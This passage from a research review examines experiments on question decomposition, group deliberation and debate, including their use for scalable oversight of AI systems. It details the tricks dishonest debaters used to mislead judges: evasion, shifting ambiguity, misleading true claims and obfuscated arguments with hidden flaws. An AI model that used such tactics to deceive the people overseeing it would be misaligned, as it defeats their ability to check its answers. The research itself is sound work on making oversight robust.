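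Splitting a question into more parts doesn't necessarily produce a better answer. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that "dogmatic decompositions performed at the expense of conceptual simplicity" may produce worse inferences than unaided judgment. This is a particular danger when an arbiter or a rulebook requires Alice to keep splitting a question that she understands better as a whole.

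### Groups that break a question down together

When people discuss a question, they can do more than combine their separate guesses. Joaquin Navajas, Tamara Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live crowd of 5,180 people general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Each person answered alone, then joined a group of five that tried to agree on a joint answer. The average of four joint answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The researchers had no record of the conversations, so they couldn't tell how the groups had reached their answers.

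Navajas and several others at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires later moved the discussions into online chatrooms, where they could read every message. *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications*, reports three studies with 900 people in Argentina.

All three studies used the same eight questions, including how many goals were scored at the 2014 World Cup, how many episodes of *Friends* there are, and how many steps there are inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. Participants first answered all eight alone. They then spent up to five minutes on each of four randomly chosen questions, usually in a group of four. Finally, they answered all eight alone again. To average errors across questions, the researchers divided each answer's error by a measure of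 how widely answers to that question varied.

#### Study 1: free discussion

In the first study, 125 groups of four talked however they liked. Their joint answers had an average error of 0.72, while the average of the members' first guesses had an error of 1.18. This difference is large, at 0.95 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). A fair test of discussion has to compare it with averaging, and here discussion was more accurate.

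The comparison still favours the groups in one respect, because they had more time per question. People first had five minutes to answer all eight questions alone, or less than 40 seconds for each. A group then had five minutes for one question. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues acknowledge that this extra attention could partly explain why individuals improved more on the questions they had discussed. It could equally have helped the joint answers, so part of the gain may come from thinking longer rather than talking.

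The choice of average matters as well. In the researchers' example, four people guess that the Eiffel Tower is 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres tall. The mean is 400, and the average of the two middle guesses is 350. Since the tower is 324 metres tall, dropping the extremes cuts the error from 76 metres to 26. A group that beats the mean may therefore not have beaten the best simple way of combining its guesses.

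Ten trained raters then read the conversations and scored each one from 0 to 10 on two scales. The first measured how far the group had shared and combined its initial guesses. The second measured how far it had broken the question into parts and worked out a new answer. The researchers call this second approach "collective Fermi estimation", after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for such rough calculations. Groups tended to use one approach or the other rather than both.

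Groups that did more decomposition gave more accurate answers, but the correlation with error was only −0.20, so the ratings accounted for about 4% of the variation. Initial accuracy and conversation length don't explain the correlation, since these groups' members had not been more accurate to begin with and longer conversations were not reliably better. When the researchers excluded the quarter of conversations on which the raters disagreed most, the correlation weakened to −0.08. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues describe the result as unchanged, presumably because it was still statistically significant, but a correlation of that size has little practical importance.

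Two of the conversations, both about the number of steps inside the Obelisk, illustrate the styles. One group reasoned that the monument was about 70 metres tall, like a 20-storey building, so ten steps per floor would make 200. Someone thought 15 steps per floor was more realistic, which gave 300. Another member found that too high, and they settled on 250. The true number is 206, so their corrections worsened a nearly correct first estimate. The second group mostly traded guesses of 75, 400, 100 and 300, and also settled on 250. The average of their four guesses is 219. The researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, so they are not evidence about which style usually works better, but they show that an intelligent discussion can end further from the truth than simple averaging.

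#### Study 2: an instruction to decompose

Groups that choose to break questions down may differ from other groups in ways nobody measured. The second study therefore randomly assigned 60 groups to watch one of two short videos. Half learned to divide the question into smaller estimates and calculate an answer from them. The others learned to share their first guesses and combine them however they liked. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance.

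The groups that broke the question into parts had smaller errors (*d* = 0.26, *p* = 0.04). Raters who didn't know which video a group had seen confirmed that the instructions had changed how people talked. In an additional analysis, the joint answer was more accurate than 73% of members' own first guesses in the decomposition groups and 63% in the others. Very few groups gave the exact answer, and the effect was almost the same without them, so looking up answers online probably doesn't explain it.

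If both sets of errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, a *d* of 0.26 means an answer from a decomposition group would be more accurate than one from a pooling group about 57% of the time. ScienceAlert's statement that the decomposition groups "consistently" did better is too strong for an effect of this size.

The evidence for the effect is also weaker than the *p*-value suggests. Tom Stafford, who writes a newsletter about reasoning, praised the researchers' open data and advance registration but noted in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* that 30 groups in each condition are too few for a well-powered study. Detecting a *d* of 0.26 four times out of five takes more than 200 independent observations in each condition. The test also appears to have treated each conversation as a separate observation, although every group held four. With 30 independent observations in each condition,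 a *d* of 0.26 would give a test statistic of about 1, but the study reports 2.1. If some groups are better than others, a group's four answers are not independent, and the true *p*-value is higher than 0.04.

The study had no control groups that talked freely without instructions, so it can't show whether decomposition helped or the instruction to pool guesses did harm. The video's instruction to compare numbers may have stopped people from discussing the Obelisk's height as they normally would have. The groups in the first study talked freely, but they aren't a suitable control because they were about five years younger on average and participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

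#### Study 3: the same method, alone

The third study taught all participants to break questions into parts. Eighty people worked in 20 groups, and another 80 worked alone, writing out their reasoning in an empty chatroom. When everyone answered individually at the end, those who had worked in groups made smaller errors (again *d* = 0.26). Those who had worked alone also improved on their first guesses for the questions they had worked through, but by less than the group participants.

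Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that decomposition works better in groups than when researchers combine the answers of people who decomposed separately, and Stafford describes the result the same way. But the analysis compares the errors of individuals. Unlike people who worked alone, each member of a group of four had heard three other people's ideas. The analysis therefore doesn't show whether group members benefited from reasoning together or just from having more information.

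To separate these, the researchers could put the solo participants into sets of four after the experiment and average each set's answers. If the four errors were independent, averaging would halve the typical random error, which could close much of the gap. Averaging group members' final answers would help less, because they had just tried to agree on a number. This analysis needs no new participants. Until someone does it, the study can't show that Alice and Bob should decompose a question together rather than separately and then average their answers.

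The number of groups is a problem here too. Four people who have discussed a question tend to give similar answers afterwards, so 80 people in 20 groups provide much less information than 80 people who never met. The main statistical model accounted for differences between questions but not between groups.

To find out why groups might do better, the researchers counted phrases such as "too much", "too little" and "better", which people use to correct an estimate. Groups used these phrases far more often than people working alone, and people who used or heard more of them made smaller errors afterwards. However, the phrases did not predict accuracy in the first study, and in the second they were about equally common under both instructions. If group members do catch each other's mistakes, they seem to do so whether or not they are decomposing.

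### Small numbers, small effects

Under MacGregor and Armstrong's rule, decomposition shouldn't have helped the groups in Buenos Aires, because none of the eight answers has more than five digits. The largest is the length of an underground line, 10,800 metres, and the question about the population of South America asked for the answer in millions. In the Oregon experiment, decomposition made estimates worse for most questions with answers this small.

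The two results may differ for several reasons. The people in Oregon had to use the parts they were given, even when they had no idea about one of them. The groups could choose parts that somebody knew about and abandon a line of reasoning that led to an absurd total. If that explains the difference, choosing one's own subquestions would help a group even if it hinders someone working alone. The experiments also used different comparisons. The Oregon experiment compared decomposition with a direct guess, while the second Buenos Aires study compared it with the answer four people reached by trading numbers for a few minutes, which might be worse than a simple average. The effect is also uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance.

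An experiment could decide between the first two explanations by giving some groups a list of parts, letting others find their own, and comparing both with the average of everyone's first guesses. If choice is what matters, the groups that found their own parts should be more accurate than both the other groups and the average.

### Does the skill carry over?

Two experiments are relevant to Christiano's hope that Alice and Bob will do better on questions they never discussed, although neither was designed to test it.

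In *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984) gave college students problems in which they had to combine evidence about a particular case with how common something is in general, which people tend to ignore. Students who received a step-by-step calculation did distinctly better on the first problem. On a second problem, without the calculation, they did no better than students who had never had help. A tutorial that explained the reasoning worked better, and its benefit partly carried over to the second problem. Of the students who took it, 42% came close to the right answer on the first problem and 31% on the second.

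The third Buenos Aires study is less encouraging. Participants all learned to break questions into parts and practised on four questions before answering all eight again. On the four they had not practised, they improved only slightly, whether they had worked in groups (*d* = 0.08) or alone (*d* = 0.06). Time may be part of the reason, since five minutes for all eight questions is hardly enough for careful calculation. The questions also had little in common, so someone who learned that the Obelisk has fewer steps than she thought had no reason to change her estimate of how much ice cream Argentines eat.

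Christiano's claim is about many rounds of correction on related questions. Testing it would require a set of questions on which the same mistaken intuition causes repeated errors, such as questions about the effects of different tariffs in his example of the economist. People would work through some of the questions and then answer the rest.

### Guesses without much conviction

These people had little reason to defend their first answers. Few of them probably cared how many episodes of *Friends* there are, and the groups were trying to agree. Alice and Bob, however, may have argued about AI for years, and they may reject a subquestion because they can see how its answer would affect their position. People in the estimation experiments could also recombine the parts easily, usually by multiplying them. No such formula turns a view about chimps and evolution into a view about takeoff speeds.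 Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues say that their findings apply most directly to a narrow class of estimation problems.

None of the experiments had an arbiter either. When members of a group disagreed about the number of steps on each floor, they had to settle it themselves, often by choosing a number in the middle. Judy might have told the first Obelisk group to keep its ten steps per floor, or she might have insisted on 15.

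Some procedures, such as Delphi, impose structure without breaking the question into parts. In a Delphi exercise, people give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of confident or senior people. A future version of the Buenos Aires experiments could usefully compare Delphi with decomposition, provided that every condition allows the same amount of time. If Delphi groups did as well as groups that decomposed the question, reconsidering it and knowing something about other people's answers would be enough to explain the improvement. If the groups that decomposed still did better, more of the improvement could be attributed to decomposition itself.

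## Experiments with human disputants and an arbiter

The Buenos Aires groups had no arbiter to settle their disagreements. Other researchers have given disputants an arbiter, usually called a judge, and measured how often the judge reaches the right answer. In most of these experiments the researchers assign the sides, so one disputant has to defend an answer he knows is wrong. The results can't show whether the disputants' own beliefs become more accurate.

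Assigning sides also rules out the usual baseline, the midpoint of the disputants' stated views, because it is always 50% when Alice has to argue for one answer and Bob for the other. Researchers have to compare Judy's verdicts with something else, such as her accuracy when she reads no arguments or hears only one side, and the choice affects what the result means.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

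The research organisation Ought tested decomposition and arbiters together in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). It used factored evaluation, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument. If this works, a group of people could check an argument too long for any one of them to read.

For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert on Ought's staff wrote a claim about the review that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims, each supported by short quotations from the review. A second expert picked out quotations that counted against steps in the argument. Judges who had not read the review each looked at one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Some saw a subclaim and its quotations. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and had to assume that the subclaims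 were true. Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

One of the arguments that fooled the judges was for the claim that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world, even though China had banned the film. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism.
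- The reviewer describes the politically charged response to the film.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

That makes five steps to judge: whether the quotations support each subclaim, and whether the subclaims together support the main claim. The flaw is in the last step. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, and the argument has no subclaim that he was glad about the spread of its politics in particular. The judges didn't notice this gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules only allowed rebuttals in the form of quotations, and no quotation from the review could show that the argument was missing something.

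#### How accurate the verdicts were

Ought's main analysis covers 49 of the arguments and 2,722 judgments. It compares the full two-level arguments with one-level versions, which put the quotations directly under the main claim, and with the claim alone.

| | Claim alone | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
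| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The first two columns add up to 51 arguments, apparently because they include the two that Ought left out elsewhere.)

With only 49 arguments, the figure of 0.69 has a margin of error of about 0.13, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.82. Two levels produced 34 correct verdicts and one level produced 33, so the second level made almost no difference. Some judges of the two-level arguments also had more text to work from.

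Even this range is too generous, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the results. At least four people judged each step, and their answers varied widely. To get a single verdict, Ought took the judgment at some percentile, such as the median, and passed the step if it exceeded a threshold. Ought then searched for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true. The first column shows how much this kind of search can raise accuracy. People who saw only the claim knew nothing about the review, and when made to guess, they were right on 20 of 51 claims. With the best settings, their judgments still produced an accuracy of 0.55.

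For two-level arguments, the best settings were the first percentile and a threshold of 23%. With these settings, a step failed if, roughly, its most sceptical judge gave it less than a 23% chance. Each argument had about 32 judgments, so a single sceptic could make it fail. Less extreme settings did worse. The 25th percentile with a threshold of 50% gave an accuracy of 0.59, and the median with a threshold of 75% gave 0.55.

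The judges did detect some difference between arguments for true and false claims. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 arguments for false claims had a step rated below 25%, compared with one of the 24 for true claims. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance, but this comparison also comes from an exploratory analysis.

#### Why the verdicts were wrong

To study the mistakes, Ought used the 25th percentile and the 50% threshold, at which nine false claims got through. In eight of these cases, the judges overlooked missing evidence, as they did with the banned film. The individual steps were too complicated in eight cases as well. An argument could have several faults, so the counts overlap.

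Quotations could also mislead without their context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers but referred to immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made this clear (one had graduated from college), but no single short quotation did. This is a particular problem for factored evaluation, because a judge who sees only one step can't look for the context that would change its meaning.

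Twelve true claims failed. In eight, the experts had made mistakes when writing the claims or choosing the evidence. In six, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small argument. For example, a reviewer may spend a paragraph describing a film's scenes in a way that makes the film sound good, without stating in any one sentence that it is.

Requiring every step to pass rejects a larger share of true claims as arguments get longer. With the best settings, 42% of true claims survived, and the arguments averaged 4.2 steps. If the steps passed or failed independently, each step in an argument for a true claim passed about 81% of the time. At that rate, a 20-step argument would survive less than 2% of the time. Ought hopes to use arguments with five levels to check claims about whole collections of books. That would require judges to be far more reliable on each step, or a more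 forgiving way to combine their verdicts.

Several features of the experiment make its results hard to generalize. The expert who wrote each claim knew the purpose of the study and looked for a claim that suited a two-level argument. Many participants judged more than one step of the same argument, though Ought discarded judgments from people who said this had affected them. The ground truth was one expert's opinion, and on closer inspection three of the nine "false" claims that passed were not clearly false. The experiment also did not compare factored evaluation with having one person read the review, which would take a few minutes.

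### Debates about physics

Ought's judges saw finished arguments. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, instead describes debates at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which two people argued with each other before a judge. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics problem, while the other defended a worse answer and could mislead the judge. Both debaters knew more physics than the judge.

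The problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book that requires little mathematics but a good grasp of concepts. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside it floats in water, and the solver must say what happens to the water level when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

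At first, the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts. The researchers planned to compare the judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation, which might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But even very smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate did not get reliable results.

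The team then held debates, looked for a trick that let the dishonest side win, changed the rules to prevent it, and tried again. Beth Barnes said on the AI safety podcast AXRP in 2021 that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this. The team published no accuracy figures, so its examples show that a set of rules can fail, but not how often.

#### Tricks that beat the early rules

The dishonest debaters' simplest trick was to evade questions. For example, when the honest debater asked whether an iceberg's varying density would change the answer, the dishonest one pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections each side had answered. To stop this, the researchers made each debater break their argument into a few claims. The debaters then picked one disputed claim and argued only about that, repeating the process until the judge had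 just a narrow question to decide. The winner of this last round won the debate.

The new rules made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest side. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does sink lower and displace more water, but the overflow doesn't follow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the tub overflow, but the total displacement doesn't increase. The debater could switch meanings depending on which part the opponent attacked, and this was hard to explain to a judge in 250 characters.

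The researchers tried to fix this by letting the challenger ask what an ambiguous term means before choosing which claim to attack. In an example with small numbers, Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. When challenged, she says that five of them are no greater than 10, and that two of these are "between 5 and 10". Bob can then ask what "between" means. If Alice leaves 5 out, her count for the range is wrong, and if she includes it, her total is wrong because she has also counted 5 among the primes up to 5.

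The questions in this cross-examination have to go to a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, who doesn't know what Bob did next and so can't tailor her answer to the attack. Programmers can save a copy of an AI system but not of a person. The researchers suggested letting a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer in her place, or replaying the debate from that point.

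Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (December 2020), list further tricks and the rules they devised against them:

- A debater makes claims that are all true but give a misleading impression. The opponent can now challenge whether the claims, taken together, support the answer.
- A debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends. Choosing where the debate goes next now costs some of the debater's score.
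- A debater exaggerates. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, someone who says 99.99% will look better than someone who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Debaters now receive a score that, like the Brier score, rewards them for stating their real beliefs.

The researchers also began to screen judges. To qualify, people had to correctly answer all five questions on a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. This selected people who were paying attention but would still find the debates hard.

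### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

None of these rules dealt with obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters may know that the conclusion is false while neither can say which step is wrong. One way to construct such an argument uses only simple logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that has about a 50% chance of being true, and whose truth neither she nor Bob knows. She then makes two claims:

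1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It's the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Bob knows that Alice has made a mistake, but he can't say where without knowing whether A is true. If he picks one of the claims anyway, she defends it the same way, with another statement that neither of them knows to be true or false. After ten rounds of splitting, her full argument has 1,024 claims at the bottom, and only one is false. Bob has one chance in 1,024 of ending up at the false one, and he can honestly say only that any particular claim is probably true.

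The example of counting primes below 2¹⁰⁰ excluded this situation by assuming that Bob could always tell which half of the range had the wrong count. If he couldn't, and chose a half at random each time, he would almost certainly miss the error.

Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that mathematicians can show has smaller factors without knowing what they are. A dishonest debater who says it has none can pick a number X and claim that no factors are below X and none are above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater could reliably say which only if they could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge, because it looks different from the honest one. The judge could learn that a mistake in the proof that factors exist would be easy to find, while a mistake in the denial would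 be hard to find.

In the physics problems, honest arguments were harder to tell apart from obfuscated ones, because an honest argument could also be long and depend on every step. Two honest arguments that the researchers wrote out had about 30 claims each before they were half complete. Among the lowest-level claims, the widest disagreement between the two sides was about 100% versus 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater could then say that there must be a mistake somewhere in the steps, just as an honest debater would say about an obfuscated argument.

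This can happen even when nobody is dishonest. In one debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes, Barnes argued both sides. She was confident the distances were equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she also had an argument that one jet would go farther, based on Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but couldn't find the mistake.

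Two people following Christiano's procedure could get stuck in the same way, because Bob has to say which of Alice's answers he rejects before Judy can judge it. If Bob thinks each of 50 answers is 98% likely to be right, he has no good candidate, even though he may be confident that Alice's conclusion is wrong.

Barnes and Christiano, who designed the debates, believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics problem they had studied. A commenter asked whether they had tested if other experts could find the flaws in these arguments, and Barnes replied that they had not done so systematically. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, and it would show whether experts in general fail to find the flaws or only the people who took part in the debates.

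Several readers suggested remedies. One was for both sides to write out their whole argument before the debate, so that each could search the other's for contradictions. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. Another was to debate whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons would be hard to defend to a layperson. Someone who has solved many physics problems may only be able to say that one approach feels messy and another feels clean. More generally, she and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they can prove step by step to a layperson.

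### Making the proposer find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that shifts the job of finding a mistake from the claim's critic to its defender. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't look for a flaw. Alice then has to choose one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither of them can find a mistake, Bob wins.

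In the logic example, Bob can give each of Alice's claims a 50% chance. Alice then needs to show that one of these numbers is too low, but she doesn't know which claim is true either. Her trick depended on making Bob search for something neither of them could find, and now she has to do that search herself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win this game if she has an argument of the right kind. They also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without doing much more computation than she does. A program can create such a Bob by repeatedly playing Alice against herself and learning which of his probabilities she could fault.

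Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't much change the probability of the conclusion. The eleven-step argument from Bob's earlier split is unstable, because lowering each step from 99% to 95% cut the claim's probability to 57%. People can't reliably tell 99% from 95%, so the protocol can't rely on an argument like this even if it is correct. An argument in which several lines of evidence each support the conclusion would be more stable, because a small mistake about one of them matters less. One stable argument is enough, but for some true claims, every argument Alice can find may be unstable. The protocol will then reject a true claim, because it can't distinguish an unstable argument from an obfuscated one.

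This is a sensible choice for someone who wants to train AI systems safely and can tolerate losing some correct answers. It is less attractive for settling a dispute between two people about the future, because rejecting Alice's argument isn't evidence that Bob is right. Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments, with steps at 99% and above, also look as if they would fail.

The proof needs other conditions that human disputants don't meet. It assumes that the final human judgments are correct, and that Bob can practise against Alice at length while her strategy stays fixed. Its guarantee for Bob is an average over many questions, so it implies little about any single dispute. Stability is also hard to define. The paper's original definition led to an error in the main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed the error before joining as authors, and the July 2026 version includes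 the correction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues didn't test the protocol on people, so it isn't known whether human judgments in real disputes are stable enough.

### Written arguments and live debates

Two groups of researchers at New York University used the same kind of question and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based mostly on science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The stories are unfamiliar, so a judge can't answer from general knowledge, but someone who has read the story carefully can usually answer correctly. The debaters therefore know more than the judge, and researchers can check the judge's answer against a known correct one.

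#### No benefit from written arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 freelance writers to read stories and argue for either the right answer to a question or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and up to three short quotations from the story. The researchers then asked 194 Mechanical Turk workers to choose between the two answers. Every worker could look at the story for 90 seconds, which isn't long enough to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw both sides' quotations, and some saw the story, the quotations and the arguments.

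On the largest group of questions, workers with only the story were right 68.0% of the time. Adding quotations raised this to 73.3%. Workers who also had the arguments were right 71.7% of the time, so the arguments did not improve accuracy beyond what the quotations achieved and may have slightly reduced it.

A survey afterwards gives some idea of why. Of the 91 workers who responded, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or stopped using them after finding them misleading. They had some reason for distrust, since writers earned 50 cents when a worker chose the wrong answer they had argued for, but only 10 cents when a worker chose the right one. Workers were also about one percentage point more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument, and about four points more likely for each extra quotation. Length was no guide to the correct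 answer, because arguments for correct and incorrect answers were about equally long.

The writers had not seen the opposing argument, so they couldn't respond to it. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a written reply from each side. It also replaced the crowd workers with 16 judges who had done well in a pilot, gave them five minutes for each judgment, and let them decline to answer.

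Showing judges the full exchange as well as the quotations didn't help either. Judges who saw both answered 72.2% of questions correctly and 20.7% incorrectly, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for those who saw only the quotations. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, judges in both groups declined to answer more often, and the proportion of wrong answers was almost the same. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this, since two people who rated a sample of the arguments gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average.

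#### A benefit from live debate

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the debaters could read the story but the judge could not. In each turn, they could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, asked questions or made requests, and decided whether to continue. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. They included 12 members of the university's debate team and six of the researchers.

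The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge talks to one expert, who argues for the right answer half of the time and for the wrong answer otherwise. To make up for the missing opponent, the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. By a simple calculation, the difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 20 percentage points. The researchers report a *p*-value of 0.04, which remained just under 0.05 when they allowed for differences between judges.

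The timing of the conditions further weakens the evidence. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, so participants already had plenty of experience with debates while they were still learning how to question a consultant. This could have made consultancy look worse than it is.

Consultancy looks worse when judges are scored on their probabilities than when they are scored on accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they asked for another round. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. Debate judges averaged −0.89 and consultancy judges −1.24. Even without the penalty for extra rounds, which averaged at most 0.2, the consultancy judges would have done slightly better by saying 50% every time. They picked the right answer three times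 out of four, but they were often confident when they were wrong. Debate judges were better calibrated, though they too were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they tested different things. Parrish and her colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has the quotations, while Michael and colleagues tested whether a judge does better with two opposed experts than with one who may be lying. An opponent could make a judge more accurate just by supplying the quotations that a dishonest consultant would leave out. If so, the arguments in a live debate might add as little to accuracy as the written ones did.

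The errors in the live experiment support this explanation. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did, 5.8% on average compared with 3.5%, so the problem was not the amount of quoted text. The judge needed a quotation chosen by someone with an interest in the other answer. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn experiment, judges in the quotations-only group already had evidence chosen by both sides, and quotations were the only addition that raised accuracy.

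Michael and colleagues offer other explanations for the difference. Their debates had no fixed end, so a debater who lied always risked exposure in the next round. Judges could ask about whatever confused them, and they had to rely on the debaters because they couldn't skim the story. In the written experiments, someone with only 90 seconds and well-chosen search terms could already answer two-thirds of the questions, which left less room for arguments to help.

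The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to let the judge ask questions. In pilot debates where judges could not ask any, Michael and colleagues found that judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and that honest debaters stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been. This comparison was informal. The early physics debates at OpenAI show that a judge who can ask questions may still fail, even with an hour.

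Time by itself probably explains little. Pilot judges in the single-turn experiment did about equally well with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and most workers in the main experiment answered before the 90-second limit. The two-turn experiment allowed five minutes and still found no benefit. More time may matter when judges can use it to get new evidence, but these judges could do that only by reading more of the story.

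Skill is harder to assess. Most of the live debaters had at least a year of competitive experience, and the freelance writers had a different kind of experience. But even the live debaters made many mistakes. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest side had failed to use important evidence, and in a third of them the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides. The better half of the judges were right at least 90% of the time. In a parallel set of debates between AI systems, which argued less well, the second debater made no clear difference. Better debaters would avoid the honest side's mistakes but would also tell more convincing lies, and these results don't show which effect would be larger.

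An experimenter could distinguish between the explanations by hiding the story from every judge and varying what else the judges receive. One group would see only quotations chosen by both sides. Another would also read arguments, a third would follow a live debate in silence, and a fourth could ask questions. If the first group did as well as the others, the judges would need the disputants to find the evidence but not to argue about it.

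The subject being debated may matter more than any of these details. Michael and colleagues didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, whereas Barnes and Christiano thought they could build one for every question they studied. A dispute about a story usually depends on a few passages, and an honest debater who has read the story can show them to the judge. The physics debaters had no such text to quote. They had to get the judge to follow a chain of reasoning, and when it was long enough, they couldn't always find the flawed step themselves.

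## Experiments with AI systems as debaters or arbiters

Two people cannot easily repeat the same dispute, because they remember the first attempt. With AI systems, researchers can reset the memory, change one rule, and repeat a dispute thousands of times on questions with known answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) analysed 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges.

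Most of this work belongs to research on "scalable oversight", the study of how a person or a weaker AI system can supervise a system that knows more than they do. This research also includes iterated amplification, another idea Christiano helped develop. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* explains, researchers using this method train an AI system on a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. Because the aim is supervision, the experiments usually measure whether the judge picks the right answer, and seldom whether the debaters end up with better beliefs.

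Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see, as Michael and colleagues had done with human debaters. People who judged these debates were right up to 88% of the time, according to Rahman, Issaka and colleagues in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Zachary Kenton and colleagues added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker models judging stronger ones. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently more accurate than having the judge answer alone. Debate between AI systems therefore seemed to help mainly by giving the judge missing evidence, which is also the most likely explanation for the human results.

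### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues point out that their judges began with no strong opinion. In Christiano's procedure, Judy may be one of the disputants, who already have opinions.

Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with settled views about COVID-19. From 650 candidates in the United States, they selected 34 people who held mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks.

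For each claim, a judge first answered true or false and stated her confidence. She then had three rounds of conversation, either with two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or with a single copy that argued for an answer picked at random. The single-adviser version is the "consultancy" condition from the human experiments. All the advisers had relevant sources and cited them, and the judge answered again after the conversation. Each session took about 11 minutes, and the researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind.

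| Judges' accuracy (%) | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 | 71.1 | 63.4 | 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 | 69.0 | 59.3 | 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 | 70.1 | 61.4 | 60.0 |

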